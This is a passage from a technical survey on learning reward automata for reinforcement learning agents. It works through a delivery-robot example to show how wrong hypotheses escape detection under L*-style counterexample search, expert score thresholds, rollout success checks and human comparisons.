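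*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) calls a model of this kind a decoy. A decoy is right about everything that happens under its own best policy, but a different policy is best in reality. The paper studies learners that always choose the best option under the model that best fits their data. Such a learner can get stuck on an inferior option permanently if the possible models include a decoy, and otherwise makes that mistake less and less often. The result extends to reinforcement learning in episodes, but it assumes noisy outcomes, so that no single observation can rule out a model. Deterministic rewards violate this assumption, since one delivery with mail refutes B. The definition of a decoy still applies, so B is a decoy for the target if the mail room is off the route, and A is never one.

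One known remedy is optimism. In R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent assumes the highest possible reward for anything it has not tried often enough. Its best policy is then always either close to optimal or likely to lead it to learn something new. This resembles Theorem 5.1, but with "close to optimal" in place of "as good as predicted", because an optimistic agent doesn't undervalue what it has yet to learn. But R-max assumes that the agent can recognise every state. An agent using B can't mark "at the office with coffee and mail" as untried, because B has no separate state for it.

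More recent systems also depend on the agent's own behaviour to reveal errors. Prob-IRM, the system in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learns a new automaton when the agent produces a trace that the current one probably doesn't accept. If the automaton leaves out a better way to do the task, the agent has to find it by chance while exploring.

### What the expert's number adds

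If the expert says that 2 should be possible, the learner can reject B as soon as Storm computes a prediction of 1. The expert doesn't have to mention the mail or look at B, and the robot doesn't have to make any deliveries. But the learner then knows only that B is wrong, which isn't enough for efficient learning. L* still needs a sequence that shows the error.

By Lemma 5.1, random play finds a counterexample sequence with probability 1 if and only if the hypothesis and the target are not equivalent. Every action has a positive probability, so the agent can get from any situation to any other. If a mismatch is possible, the agent always has some chance of reaching it and eventually does. The lemma covers only sequences that the environment can produce, but errors on other sequences don't affect the agent.

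Theorem 5.2 combines the lemma with L*. If the expert's expected score is no higher than the true optimum, then with probability 1 the learner reaches a hypothesis that predicts at least the expert's score. Any hypothesis that predicts less is wrong, so random play finds a counterexample and L* builds a new hypothesis. L* does this at most as many times as the target has states. Either one of these hypotheses predicts a high enough score, or L* reaches the target, which predicts the true optimum.

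A high prediction is not enough by itself. A predicts 2 and passes the expert's check immediately, but so would a hypothesis that ignores the mail and values coffee alone at 2. The agent then tries out the hypothesis's policy, and by Theorem 5.1 it either earns what the hypothesis predicts or finds a counterexample. Because L* can go through only finitely many hypotheses, the agent eventually earns at least the expert's number. It can still lose up to the difference between that number and the true optimum. If the expert's number equals the optimum, the agent cannot settle on a decoy, because the best policy for a decoy always earns less than the optimum.

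The alternative to using an expert's score is constant exploration, as in Gaon and Brafman's method, whose agent would eventually bring the mail by chance. Rens and colleagues suggest something similar for cases where no expert's score is available, but leave it to future work. With an expert's score, the agent can stop playing randomly once its predicted score is high enough, whereas an agent that always explores keeps spending steps on random actions even after it has learned the right automaton.

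### Numbers that are too low or too high

To expose a wrong hypothesis safely, the expert's expected score must be higher than the hypothesis predicts but no higher than the true optimum. This seems easy for B, where any score above 1 and up to 2 will do. But Rens and colleagues use the average reward per step, which is harder for a person to estimate.

Suppose the robot starts at the office, in the middle of a long corridor. The coffee machine is 5 steps away, and the mail room is 5 steps beyond it. A reset takes one step and does not reduce the reward.

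| Delivery | Steps, including the reset | Reward | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | 11 | 1 | 0.0909 |
| Coffee and mail | 21 | 2 | 0.0952 |

Fetching the mail doubles the reward for a delivery but raises the average by less than 5%, because the trip is almost twice as long. If an expert gives an expected score of 0.09, B passes the check. The agent then follows B's policy indefinitely and continues to receive rewards consistent with B.

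An expert who gives an expected score of 0.1 causes a worse problem. Even the correct automaton predicts only 0.0952, so the agent rejects it and starts looking for a counterexample that doesn't exist. Rens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent given too high a score "will keep on seeking counter-examples". The agent can't conclude from a long search that the score was wrong, because the target automaton may have any number of states.

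An expert can easily overestimate the optimum. If the robot gets stuck on 5% of its moves, the best possible average in the corridor falls to 0.0907. If the expert calculated 2/21 on paper without allowing for this and rounded it down to 0.095, the search would never end, because no policy can reach that score.

The earlier version of the method, by Rens and Raskin, uses conformance testing at this point instead of random play. If the tester knows the maximum number of states in the target and the hypothesis passes every test, the expert's expected score must be too high.

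That version also works without an expert. The designer can let the agent act for a trial period and use its highest return as the threshold, but if the agent never brought the mail during the trial, B passes. In an unpredictable environment, a lucky trial can also set the threshold higher than any policy's average return. Alternatively, the designer can keep raising the threshold to the agent's best return so far plus an allowance for further improvement, but the allowance may push it above the optimum.

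### How long random play can take

A guarantee that holds "with probability 1" doesn't limit how long the search takes. In the corridor, the robot can move left, move right or reset. If it chooses uniformly, as in the proof, it resets on every third step on average and rarely gets far. It picks up both items and reaches the office without first delivering the coffee alone in only about one attempt in 229 million. On average, the search takes about 690 million steps to expose B. That may be feasible in a simulator, but a real robot taking one step per second would need almost 22 years.

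Most of this delay comes from the resets. The lemma requires each action to have a positive probability, but not an equal one. If the robot reset on only 1% of its steps and otherwise moved left or right at random, it would expose B after about 2,000 steps on average. This change is easy to make, and it is still needed when the agent has more actions. In the treasure-map world, where the agent has seven other actions, uniform play still resets on one step in eight on average.

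Random play fails in some environments even when they have no reset action. Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a chain of states with a reward only at the end, where one action leads to the next state and all others lead back to the beginning. With two actions and 20 correct choices needed in a row, random play takes about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the reward, and each further link doubles that. Langford also describes algorithms whose exploration grows only polynomially with the number of states, but they rely on observing those states, and the agent cannot observe the states missing from a hypothesis.

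### The three experiments

Rens and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks. The first is a version of Rens and Raskin's treasure hunt. In the second, an office robot asks two people whether they want mail or a doughnut and brings it to them. The third, called the cube problem, is an abstract task on a 5 × 5 grid in which the reward depends on the order in which the agent visits cells marked a and b. In all three, the agent got stuck 5% of the time.

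| Task | True optimum per step | Expert's number | Share of optimum | Membership queries | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure map | 9.884 | 9 | 91% | 835 | 509 |
| Office robot | 0.383 | 0.3 | 78% | 6,060 | 152 |
| Cube | 0.1624 | 0.15 | 92% | 850 | 248 |

The query and counterexample counts are averages over ten runs for the first two tasks and five for the cube. The method learned a correct automaton in each task. For the office robot and the cube, this automaton was smaller than the one the researchers had written, because L* merged states that behave identically. Rens, Raskin and colleagues left the office robot out of their 2021 version, *Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models*.

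The counterexample counts are puzzling. The treasure automaton has five states, so L* should need at most five counterexamples, but the reported count is 509. Rens and colleagues say the agent found these counterexamples while following its best policy, but don't explain how they counted them.

The method earned much more reward than a neural network trained by deep Q-learning. However, the comparison favours the method, because its agent knew the dynamics in advance and the network had to learn from experience. The network was also told only how many times each label had occurred, although the rewards in these tasks depend on the order of the labels.

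None of this shows how much the expert's number contributed. The cube problem is the only task for which the paper describes the number in use. There, the first hypothesis predicted less than 0.15, random play soon found a counterexample, and L* then learned the correct automaton. Rens and colleagues report no runs without a number, or with one that was too low or too high. No human expert took part, and the researchers set the numbers themselves and could compute each optimum from the correct automaton. Even so, numbers at 78% to 92% of the optimum would have let B pass in the corridor, where B predicts about 95% of the optimum.

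### If a person has to supply the rewards

The expert's check needs no rewards from the environment. Storm computes the prediction from the hypothesis and the dynamics, and the expert supplies only the expected score. This makes the check attractive for tasks whose reward only a person knows.

The rest of the method does need rewards. If a person answered the membership queries at thirty seconds each, the treasure-map task would take about seven hours and the office-robot task about 50. As with the other L* learners, a wrong answer could look like a counterexample. The labels also have to be right. Toro Icarte and colleagues find this assumption in all the reward-machine learners they list, including Rens and Raskin's.

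A person would also have to watch the rollouts. With A, they would see the robot knock over the plant on its first delivery and would probably object without being asked. With B, they would see a tidy delivery of coffee and might have no complaint, unless they could compare it with one that included the mail. If they had said a score of 2 should be possible, the robot would start to move at random. At one step per second, with resets on 1% of steps, it would take about 34 minutes on average to bring both items, and the person would have to be paying attention when it did.

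## ATIG-DIRL: testing the hypothesis by the success rate of its policy

Rens and colleagues compare the expert's number with a prediction before the robot has moved. A learner can also let the robot perform the task and count how often it succeeds. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced ATIG-DIRL, which accepts an automaton once the policy built on it succeeds often enough. A demonstrator also performs the task and tries out event sequences for the learner.

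### One round of the loop

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Given demonstrations of a task, it looks for a reward function that would explain them. The usual version attaches rewards to single states of the environment, and ATIG-DIRL adds an automaton as memory:

1. L* asks membership queries, each of which is a sequence of subgoals. The demonstrator attempts the sequence in the environment and answers yes or no according to the environment's feedback.
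2. L* proposes an automaton that accepts or rejects sequences.
3. Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward to the demonstrations on the product of environment and automaton, along with a policy for that reward.
4. The program runs the policy repeatedly and computes the success ratio, the share of rollouts that complete the task.
5. If the ratio reaches a threshold, learning stops. If not, the program searches in simulation for a sequence on which the automaton and the task disagree, and L* continues from there.

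Steps 3 to 5 make up the conjecture query, which takes the place of the equivalence query.

The fitting in step 3 assumes that demonstrators favour rewarding trajectories but don't always pick the best one. A trajectory τ has probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ r(s_t, u_t)),

where s_t and u_t are the states of the environment and the automaton at step t. Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same principle to automata and give the update rule. The reward of a pair rises if the demonstrators visit it more often than the current policy does, and falls if they visit it less often. In ATIG-DIRL, r is a neural network.

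The reward therefore comes from the demonstrations, and the automaton determines which histories the policy can tell apart.

### Good enough to act on

The conjecture query measures something narrower than whether the automaton is right on every sequence. If π_H is the policy built on hypothesis H, then

success ratio = P(the task accepts τ), over rollouts τ of π_H.

Suppose that only delivering both items counts as success, and that the learner proposes hypothesis B, which ignores the mail. In the same corridor as before, with the coffee machine 5 steps from the office and the mail room 10, the demonstrators walk to the mail room and back. They cross the stretch between the coffee machine and the mail room once in each direction, and B is in the state Coffee both times. The fitted policy can't distinguish the two crossings, so it turns left or right at random there, which reproduces the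 demonstrators' average visit counts exactly. From the coffee machine, it reaches the mail room before leaving for the office in only one run out of six, and this success ratio of 17% would fail any sensible threshold.

Here the conjecture query reveals that B is wrong, because the demonstrations include the mail and success is defined by the task. The rollouts of an agent trained on B's own rewards do not reveal this.

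B passes in a different building, where one route takes the robot to the coffee machine, the mail room and the office in that order. The robot never needs to remember the mail, because following the route succeeds every time.

Hypothesis A, which ignores the plant, passes in both buildings if the demonstrators keep clear of the plant, because the policy learns to keep clear too and never uses A's wrong transition. This may be enough for a user of this robot in this building. But if someone later uses A to score other behaviour, or to train an agent on a new map without new demonstrations, it will give full credit for coffee and mail carried past a broken plant.

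### The wrong automaton for task 3

Memarian and colleagues report that, in an intermediate round on the third of their three tasks, the automaton wrongly accepted the sequence R0 R2 R0 R1 R2 R3 R0. The sequence visits R1, R2 and R3 in order near the end, so the early visit to R2 is probably why the task rejects it. The automaton's state apparently no longer recorded that visit by the time the robot reached R1.

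The policy would be unlikely to produce this sequence, because good demonstrations don't contain it and so the fitted reward doesn't attract the robot to R2 first. It could still happen by accident, since the policy chooses partly at random, and the risk is greater if R2 lies close to the route to R1. The robot would then continue as usual, and the automaton would accept a run that fails the task.

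If the robot strays like this in a fraction s of its rollouts and nothing else goes wrong, the success ratio is 1 − s. With a threshold of 0.9, the automaton would pass if the robot strayed in at most one rollout in ten. On a map where R2 is out of the way, the automaton would pass almost every time.

The loop continued after this automaton, so its policy must have fallen short of the threshold. This sequence may not have been the cause, because a simulated search can also find sequences that the policy rarely produces. Random sampling would have been a poor way to find this sequence, since even these four labels form 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences of length seven.

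### When the training is at fault

A low ratio doesn't always mean that the automaton is wrong. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use the term "rollout method" for judging a learned reward by the behaviour of a policy trained on it. They point out that this method gives a false negative when the reward is right but training fails. In ATIG-DIRL, a false negative would make the program look for a counterexample that doesn't exist, much as an expert's number does if it is too high.

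The automaton offers a partial remedy that an ordinary reward function lacks. The program can run the labels of each failed rollout through the hypothesis. If the hypothesis accepts them, the rollout is a counterexample, and the separate search in simulation is unnecessary. If the hypothesis rejects them as well, it agrees with the task about this run, and the policy may simply need more training. (It may also lack a memory it needs. A robot that wanders up and down the corridor until time runs out fails by B's standard too.)

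False positives are harder to deal with. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user ranks three places, and the learned reward swaps the second and third. The robot still goes to the best place, but if a change in the building makes that place unreachable, it goes to the worst one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that the rollout method covers only the transitions an optimised policy visits, and warns that this could be dangerous in safety-critical settings.

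Both papers propose comparing two reward functions directly, without training a policy. The measure from Gleave and colleagues bounds how much reward an agent can lose, even if the environment's dynamics change, provided the comparison covers the transitions the agent will encounter. But like the exact equivalence check, it needs the true reward in a form a program can evaluate.

### The results

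ATIG-DIRL found the correct automaton within three rounds on all three tasks. On task 3, its policy had a success ratio of 0.96 over 10 test environments, while two baselines had 0.11 and 0.003. The gap is so large that the automaton's memory must account for most of it.

The threshold didn't make the learner stop at a wrong automaton in any of these three tasks, which is encouraging. But three tasks are few, and L* has already asked many membership queries before it proposes anything. Using several test environments partly answers the objection about false positives, since a policy that relies on a quirk of one map should fail on others. The test would still miss an error that does no harm on any of the ten maps.

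Saqur and colleagues omit the check. They search for an automaton that fits the demonstrations, with a cap on the number of states, and assume in the next step that it is perfect. Their method learned all four multi-step office tasks they tried, while two older methods without an automaton learned none. The evidence is again the reward the policy earned from the true reward function, with no person involved.

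### What a person's verdicts would cost

In the ATIG-DIRL experiments, the simulator decided whether a rollout had completed the task. A person could do this instead, and would need to judge only the rollouts in step 4 because the demonstrations supply the training reward. This would be far less work than under AFRAI-RL, where the environment's rewards also train the agent.

Memarian and colleagues don't give the number of rollouts per check. For comparison, *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with rewards from a model that interprets video, typically evaluates a policy on 20 episodes in simulation or 10 on a real robot. The table shows how a check of each size performs with a threshold of 0.9, at thirty seconds per verdict.

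| Rollouts | Time per check | A policy that succeeds 80% of the time passes | A policy that succeeds 96% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 minutes | 38% | 94% |
| 20 | 10 minutes | 21% | 96% |
| 100 | 50 minutes | 0.6% | over 99% |

Three rounds of 100 rollouts would take two and a half hours, plus the time for the membership queries. That is feasible, but ten rollouts are too few to tell a good policy from a mediocre one.

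The published comparison would take longer. A success ratio of 0.003 requires at least 286 rollouts, if every test environment had the same number. Judging that many would take about 2.4 hours for one method on one task.

More rollouts don't help if the person overlooks failures. Someone who misses half of them will see a success rate of 90% for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time. A robot that arrives with coffee and mail looks successful, even though it may have spoiled the run with a mistake several minutes earlier.

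### People who judged the robot's runs

The closest experiment with people is from the same year as ATIG-DIRL. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) asked 27 people, 15 in person and 12 by video, to teach a robot arm to set a dinner table. In the first task, the robot had to place a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl in that order, and a knife and fork at any time. In the second, the plate had to come before the bowl, the cutlery was optional, and the small plate had to stay off the table.

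The learner assigned probabilities to a set of logical formulas, each a possible version of the rules. Every participant gave two demonstrations. The robot then performed three runs that it chose itself, and the participant accepted or rejected each one.

For these runs, the learner picked the outcome whose probability of being acceptable was closest to one half, not the one most likely to be acceptable. Suppose one formula requires the plate before the bowl, and another requires the bowl but not the plate. A cautious robot places the plate and then the bowl, which satisfies both formulas, so a person watching it succeed can't tell which formula it has learned. A single verdict on a run with the bowl alone distinguishes the two.

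After training, each participant watched three test runs, and none of the 81 ended in a wrong table setting. Yet the learner's most probable formula was the true one for only 14 of 21 people on the first task and 2 of 6 on the second. So in 11 of 27 cases the success rate was perfect although the most probable formula was wrong, in six of them by a single clause. The policy took all the likely formulas into account, which helps explain why it made no mistakes. A learner that accepted one automaton because of its success rate would lack this protection on a new task.

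The conditions were favourable because the researchers told participants which table setting to teach, and a run had at most five placements. Three successes out of three are also weak evidence about any one robot, since a policy that succeeds only 37% of the time would do that one time in twenty.

Later work gives people other roles. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated trajectories in place of a program, and the resulting policies did slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. The learned reward was not an automaton. In *ARM-FM* (Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), one large pretrained model writes a reward automaton from a task description and another criticises it. A person may then approve the draft or send corrections. To do so, they must read a specification and confirm that it is right, which people did badly in the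 experiments with temporal logic.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a method for teachers who can only judge single runs. The learner compares its current formula with a rival and asks the teacher to judge a run that one accepts and the other rejects. It can restrict itself to runs that the environment allows, in which case it treats two formulas as equivalent if no possible run separates them. After ten initial verdicts, it needed an average of 2.5 more with this restriction and 6.2 without it. It identified all 36 targets when it compared every rival, but it is guaranteed to find a target only if that target is in the class of formulas it searches. A program played the teacher in these experiments too, and Roy and Huang leave a study with people to future work.

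## Counterexamples that turn up in use

The classical bounds on learning automata hold even if the teacher always returns the least helpful counterexample. In practice, counterexamples come from events such as a robot breaking a plant on a trial run or a user complaining about a delivery, and nobody selects them to be unhelpful. Learning might therefore take far fewer rounds than the classical bounds suggest.

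Suppose a robot delivers parcels to 20 offices, and each candidate automaton rewards deliveries to just one of them. If the learner proposes office 7 and the right one is office 12, the hypothesis and the target disagree only about deliveries to those two offices. An unhelpful teacher can answer that office 7 earns nothing, and can keep ruling out only the proposed office for 19 proposals. A teacher who picks one of the two disagreements at random reveals the right office half the time, so the learner needs just under three proposals on average.

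In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) start from an abstract version of this example and ask which other ways of producing counterexamples make learning just as fast.

### Symmetric counterexamples

In their model, the learner has a finite list of candidates that includes the target, and proposes one candidate per round. The environment either accepts the candidate or returns a sequence to which the candidate assigns the wrong value, together with the correct value. The learner makes no membership queries.

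The environment must also be symmetric. If the hypothesis h and the target c swapped places, it would return the same sequence, or draw it from the same distribution:

CE(h, c) = CE(c, h).

The choice may depend on earlier proposals. Random test sequences meet this condition, and so does a fixed list of tests if the environment returns the first test to which h and c assign different values. Angluin and Dohrn (2017) had already shown in *The Power of Random Counterexamples* that log₂ N proposals are enough on average for N candidates when counterexamples are random.

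The new bounds depend on the Littlestone dimension d of the list. To define it, suppose a questioner asks about one sequence at a time, allows two possible answers to each question, and chooses each question based on the answers so far. The dimension is the largest number of questions for which every possible series of answers fits some candidate. It is at most log₂ N and can be much smaller. For the 20 offices it is 1, because the answer "yes, office 7" leaves only one candidate, so a second question could not have two possible answers.

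Braverman and colleagues prove that the learner needs at most 2d + 1 proposals on average, so at most three for the offices. For every list there is also a symmetric environment that forces at least d/2 proposals on average.

*Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) shows that d grows no faster than about n log n for automata with n states and two labels. By contrast, Angluin proved that equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn automata in polynomial time. In the delivery example, there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ reward automata with up to seven states, five labels and three values, so the learner needs at most 199 proposals on average. L\* needs at most seven proposals, but it also needs answers to about 120 membership queries.

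However, the bound applies to the number of proposals, not to computing time. The learner's strategy requires a calculation over all remaining candidates, which is infeasible when there are nearly 2¹⁰⁰ of them. The learner also has to know how the environment produces counterexamples.

The list must also be finite. If there are infinitely many offices and the right one is far enough down the corridor, random counterexamples might almost never include it, so no single bound covers every target. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) recovers a bound for some infinite lists by assuming the target is also drawn at random. This doesn't help with the list of all automata, whose Littlestone dimension is infinite, so a designer still has to guess the maximum number of states, as with the W-method.

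### Why symmetry is enough

After each counterexample, the learner removes the candidates that assign it the wrong value. If h and c differ on a sequence x, the candidates that agree with h about x and those that agree with c about x cannot both still have dimension d. If they did, the questioner could ask about x first and then ask d more questions after either answer, so the dimension before the split would have been at least d + 1.

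Let s(h, c) be the probability that the dimension stays at d when the learner proposes h and the target is c. Swapping h and c doesn't change the distribution of x, so

s(h, c) + s(c, h) ≤ 1.

We can treat the round as a game in which the learner picks h and an opponent picks the target c. If the learner knew the opponent's probabilities for each candidate, it could copy them, and the dimension would stay the same at most half the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner has one way of randomising h that achieves the same bound against every target, so it doesn't need to know those probabilities.

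Each round therefore lowers the dimension with probability at least one half, so each step takes at most two rounds on average. With d steps and one more round for the final proposal, the expected total is at most 2d + 1 rounds.

The same argument works if the target changes between rounds, as long as the new target agrees with every answer so far. This suits a person who decides about the plant only when they see it break.

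### Stopping before the target is found

The environment must accept the target, but it may also accept an earlier hypothesis as good enough. This is realistic, since users stop complaining long before a product is perfect. However, the theorem only limits the number of rounds until the environment accepts some hypothesis, so the bound would hold even if the environment accepted every hypothesis and the run ended after one round.

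Braverman and colleagues suggest a more informative measure as future work. If the environment tests a random series of sequences and the first mismatch is the 1,000th, the hypothesis probably errs on about one such sequence in a thousand. One could then count the rounds until mismatches come that late. As with REMAP's sample bound, how informative this is about the agent's reward depends on where the sequences come from.

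### Rollouts are not symmetric

A rollout depends on the hypothesis because the hypothesis was used to train the agent. This alone doesn't violate the condition, since every counterexample depends on the hypothesis in some way. The problem is that the hypothesis shapes how the agent acts, while the target is used only to judge the result.

The two wrong hypotheses from the delivery example show the difference. Suppose the agent is fully trained, the plant stands on the shortest route, and the mail room is off it. In the swapped cases, the teacher really doesn't care about the plant, or about the mail.

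| Hypothesis | Target | Agent's run | Predicted value | True value | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ignores the plant | Seven-state automaton | c m p o | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Seven-state automaton | A | c m o | 2 | 2 | No |
| B, ignores the mail | Seven-state automaton | c o | 1 | 1 | No |
| Seven-state automaton | B | c m o | 2 | 1 | Yes |

Rollouts don't meet the symmetry condition, which requires the same answer in both rows of each pair. Swapping hypothesis and target turns an over-valuing error, which rollouts tend to expose, into an under-valuing one, which they can miss. The bound of 2d + 1 therefore doesn't apply. When the agent trained on B never produces a mismatch, the environment in effect accepts B, which the model allows.

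In the parcel example, learning from rollouts is as slow as learning from the worst teacher. An agent trained on office 7 goes to office 7 and earns nothing, so the learner rules out only one office per round and may need 19 rounds. The agent's training makes these counterexamples as unhelpful as if someone had chosen them to be.

Braverman and colleagues are thinking of systems such as language models, whose users flag bad responses. The user writes the prompt and the model determines only the response, so the choice of test cases depends much less on the hypothesis than it does with a reward automaton. With a reward automaton, the test case is the run, which the agent chooses.

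Some kinds of rollout do meet the condition. An agent that acts at random behaves the same way whatever the hypothesis, and an agent early in its training nearly does too. A designer could also record a set of runs once and check every hypothesis against them in the same order.

Demonstrations can also restore the balance. Suppose a coin toss before each run decides whether the trained robot or an expert performs it, and the learner receives the first run to which the hypothesis assigns the wrong value. If the expert behaves like an agent trained on the target, this arrangement is symmetric, because swapping hypothesis and target only swaps the two performers. The expert would reveal the right office in half the parcel rounds, and would expose B by bringing the mail. Braverman and colleagues don't discuss this arrangement, which would require their learner to predict how an agent trained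 on each candidate behaves.

User complaints are probably biased in the same way as rollouts, because few users complain about mail they never expected. A complaint may also leave out the correct value. With k possible values, the bound for symmetric environments then rises to the order of d × k × log k, and for some lists no learner can do better. With only two values, the omission doesn't matter, because ruling out one leaves the other. But a complaint must identify the run, because Wissmann proved that learning in polynomially many queries is impossible if the learner is told only "no".

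At the other extreme, Kumar, Chen and Singla study teachers who choose the most helpful counterexample, in *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm*. A person who knows the right office would name it. To choose this well, the teacher must see what the hypothesis is missing, which is much harder with an automaton than with an office number.

### When the teacher doesn't know

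The person will have no firm opinion about some of the runs that turn up in use. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) lets the teacher answer "don't know". Its automata accept or reject sequences, and the teacher has a set of targets, any of which will do. "Yes" means that every target accepts the sequence, "no" means that every target rejects it, and "don't know" means that some targets accept it and others reject it.

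The teacher can also relate two sequences without judging either one. Suppose a person isn't sure whether c p o is acceptable, because the coffee arrives but the plant is broken. They may still say that if c p o is acceptable, so is c m p o, which also brings the mail. A hypothesis that accepts c p o and rejects c m p o is then wrong.

The learner keeps a table like the one in L\*, but with blanks. A logic solver fills the blanks so that the table yields an automaton and satisfies all the stated relations. If this is impossible, the solver identifies the conflicting requirements, and the learner uses them to choose which prefixes to add. If some acceptable target has n states, the learner finishes after at most n − 1 such extensions. The table can grow exponentially, though this is less likely if the teacher gives enough definite answers.

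Stan and colleagues tested the method on 28 models of systems such as communication protocols. The learner had to find an automaton that proves the system can never reach a forbidden configuration. When the teacher could answer "don't know", the learner solved 23 models, compared with 17 when the teacher answered "no" instead and 18 when it answered "yes". But on the 13 models that every version solved, the "don't know" version averaged 203 membership queries, compared with 146 for the "yes" version.

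A program played the teacher, but a person could answer the membership queries and supply the relations. The person could supply them by comparing pairs of sequences. Under the assumption that Shah and colleagues made for their fixed list of candidates, judging the second sequence at least as good as the first implies that if the first is acceptable, so is the second. Relating 20 undecided sequences would take up to 190 comparisons, or about 95 minutes at thirty seconds each. The final check would still need a program, because it searches all sequences for a violation.

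Human teachers can easily misuse "don't know", because the learner treats it as allowing either answer. If a person says it because they haven't yet thought about the plant, the solver may choose "accept" and produce the same error as hypothesis A.

A person might also guess instead of admitting uncertainty. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez model a teacher who may answer a membership query wrongly, and will repeat the wrong answer if asked again, but who always gives valid counterexamples. This model fits a person who answers hypothetical questions unreliably but can recognise a failed delivery when it happens.

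### A language model as the learner

In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) use a language model to learn a regular expression, a text pattern equivalent to an automaton that accepts or rejects strings. The model receives labelled strings and proposes a pattern. A program with access to the target then returns up to 250 counterexamples per round, for up to 12 rounds. Unlike a trained agent, the program checks for errors in both directions, sampling both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected strings.

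The main experiments used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on targets with three to nine states. The table gives success rates for the hardest patterns, which nest repetitions four deep in the simple notation and two deep in the extended one. The last column gives the rates when the model also reviews its failures and repairs patterns that don't fit the examples.

| Notation | Random examples only | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, reflection and repair |
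|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the counterexamples. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, reached 85.7% on the hardest simple patterns with the full method. L\* would learn all these targets exactly with at most nine equivalence queries, but it also needs membership queries, which the language model doesn't use.

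A person could not replace this program, because judging 3,000 strings at thirty seconds each would take 25 hours, and the person would first have to find strings that the pattern gets wrong. But Liu and colleagues point out that a teacher can check a proposal against known tests or constraints without knowing the target. A person could state a rule such as "a delivery after the plant breaks earns nothing", and a program could search hypothesis A for a violation and find p c o. A would still pass if the person did not think to include a rule about the plant.

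Grouping similar counterexamples, as the program in the experiment did, might also help with such gaps. There, S[0-9]#run stood for ten strings, and for simple patterns nested three deep, grouping raised the success rate from 52% to 76%. The grouping relied on the target, which a person can't write down, but a program could instead group labels that the hypothesis treats alike. For hypothesis A, it would report that coffee brought to the office earns 1 whether the robot first did nothing of interest or broke the plant. A person who had never thought about the plant would then see it mentioned and could object before the robot broke it.

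## Showing agent rollouts to a person for comparison

A person who cannot put a number on a delivery may still know which of two deliveries was better. This suggests another substitute for the equivalence query. A program trains an agent on the hypothesis and shows a person pairs of its runs, and the question is whether the person ranks them as the hypothesis does. In full, the procedure has five steps:

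1. The program trains an agent on the product of environment and hypothesis. Any learning algorithm that converges will settle on the best policy for the hypothesis, as *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out.
2. It samples rollouts of this policy and pairs them, either with each other or with runs from another source.
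3. It asks the person which run in each pair is better, or whether they are equal.
4. It computes the hypothesis's value for both runs, which gives a predicted order.
5. If the person's answer differs from the predicted order, the hypothesis is wrong and the learner has to revise it. If enough answers match, learning stops.

No published system seems to do all of this for reward automata, although the parts exist separately. Shah and colleagues learn automata from comparisons, but a solver picks the sequences and they don't train an agent on the hypothesis. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also learns automata from comparisons. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses pairs of agent trajectories, but fits a tree-shaped reward function to the answers. *RLAF* (2025) uses an automaton to supply the preferences rather than learning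 one from them. The delivery robot analysis below is therefore a derivation that has not been tested experimentally. The experimental evidence comes from systems that learn other kinds of reward function.

### What rankings leave open

If the person's answers match on every possible pair, the hypothesis ranks all sequences correctly. Hsiung and colleagues call this order-respecting equivalence. For every two sequences s and t, whichever of the relations =, > and < holds between the target's values for s and t must also hold between the hypothesis's values. (As printed, their definition asks only for some relation that holds under both automata or under neither. Every pair has one, since two automata can use up at most two of the three relations, so they must mean the stricter version.)

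A hypothesis can meet this condition and still make the robot behave wrongly. Suppose it has the target's seven states and ranks every pair correctly, but values a delivery of coffee and mail at 1.5 instead of 2. In the corridor, delivering coffee alone takes 11 steps and delivering both items takes 21, so even with the correct value, fetching the mail raises the average reward per step only slightly. With a value of 1.5, the average for both items falls to 0.0714, below the 0.0909 for coffee alone, and the robot leaves the mail behind. Any value below 21/11, or about 1.91, has this effect, and no comparison of single deliveries can detect the error.

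Comparisons of longer stretches can help. In 231 steps, the robot can make 21 deliveries of coffee alone or 11 deliveries of both items. If the person prefers the 11 double deliveries, and values add up over a shift, a double delivery must be worth more than 21/11 times as much as a single one. This inequality is enough for the robot to make the right choice in this corridor, even though the person has still not given a number.

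Another approach infers sizes from how often people disagree with themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, train a neural network to predict rewards from comparisons of short video clips. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, they model the probability that a person prefers the first as

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

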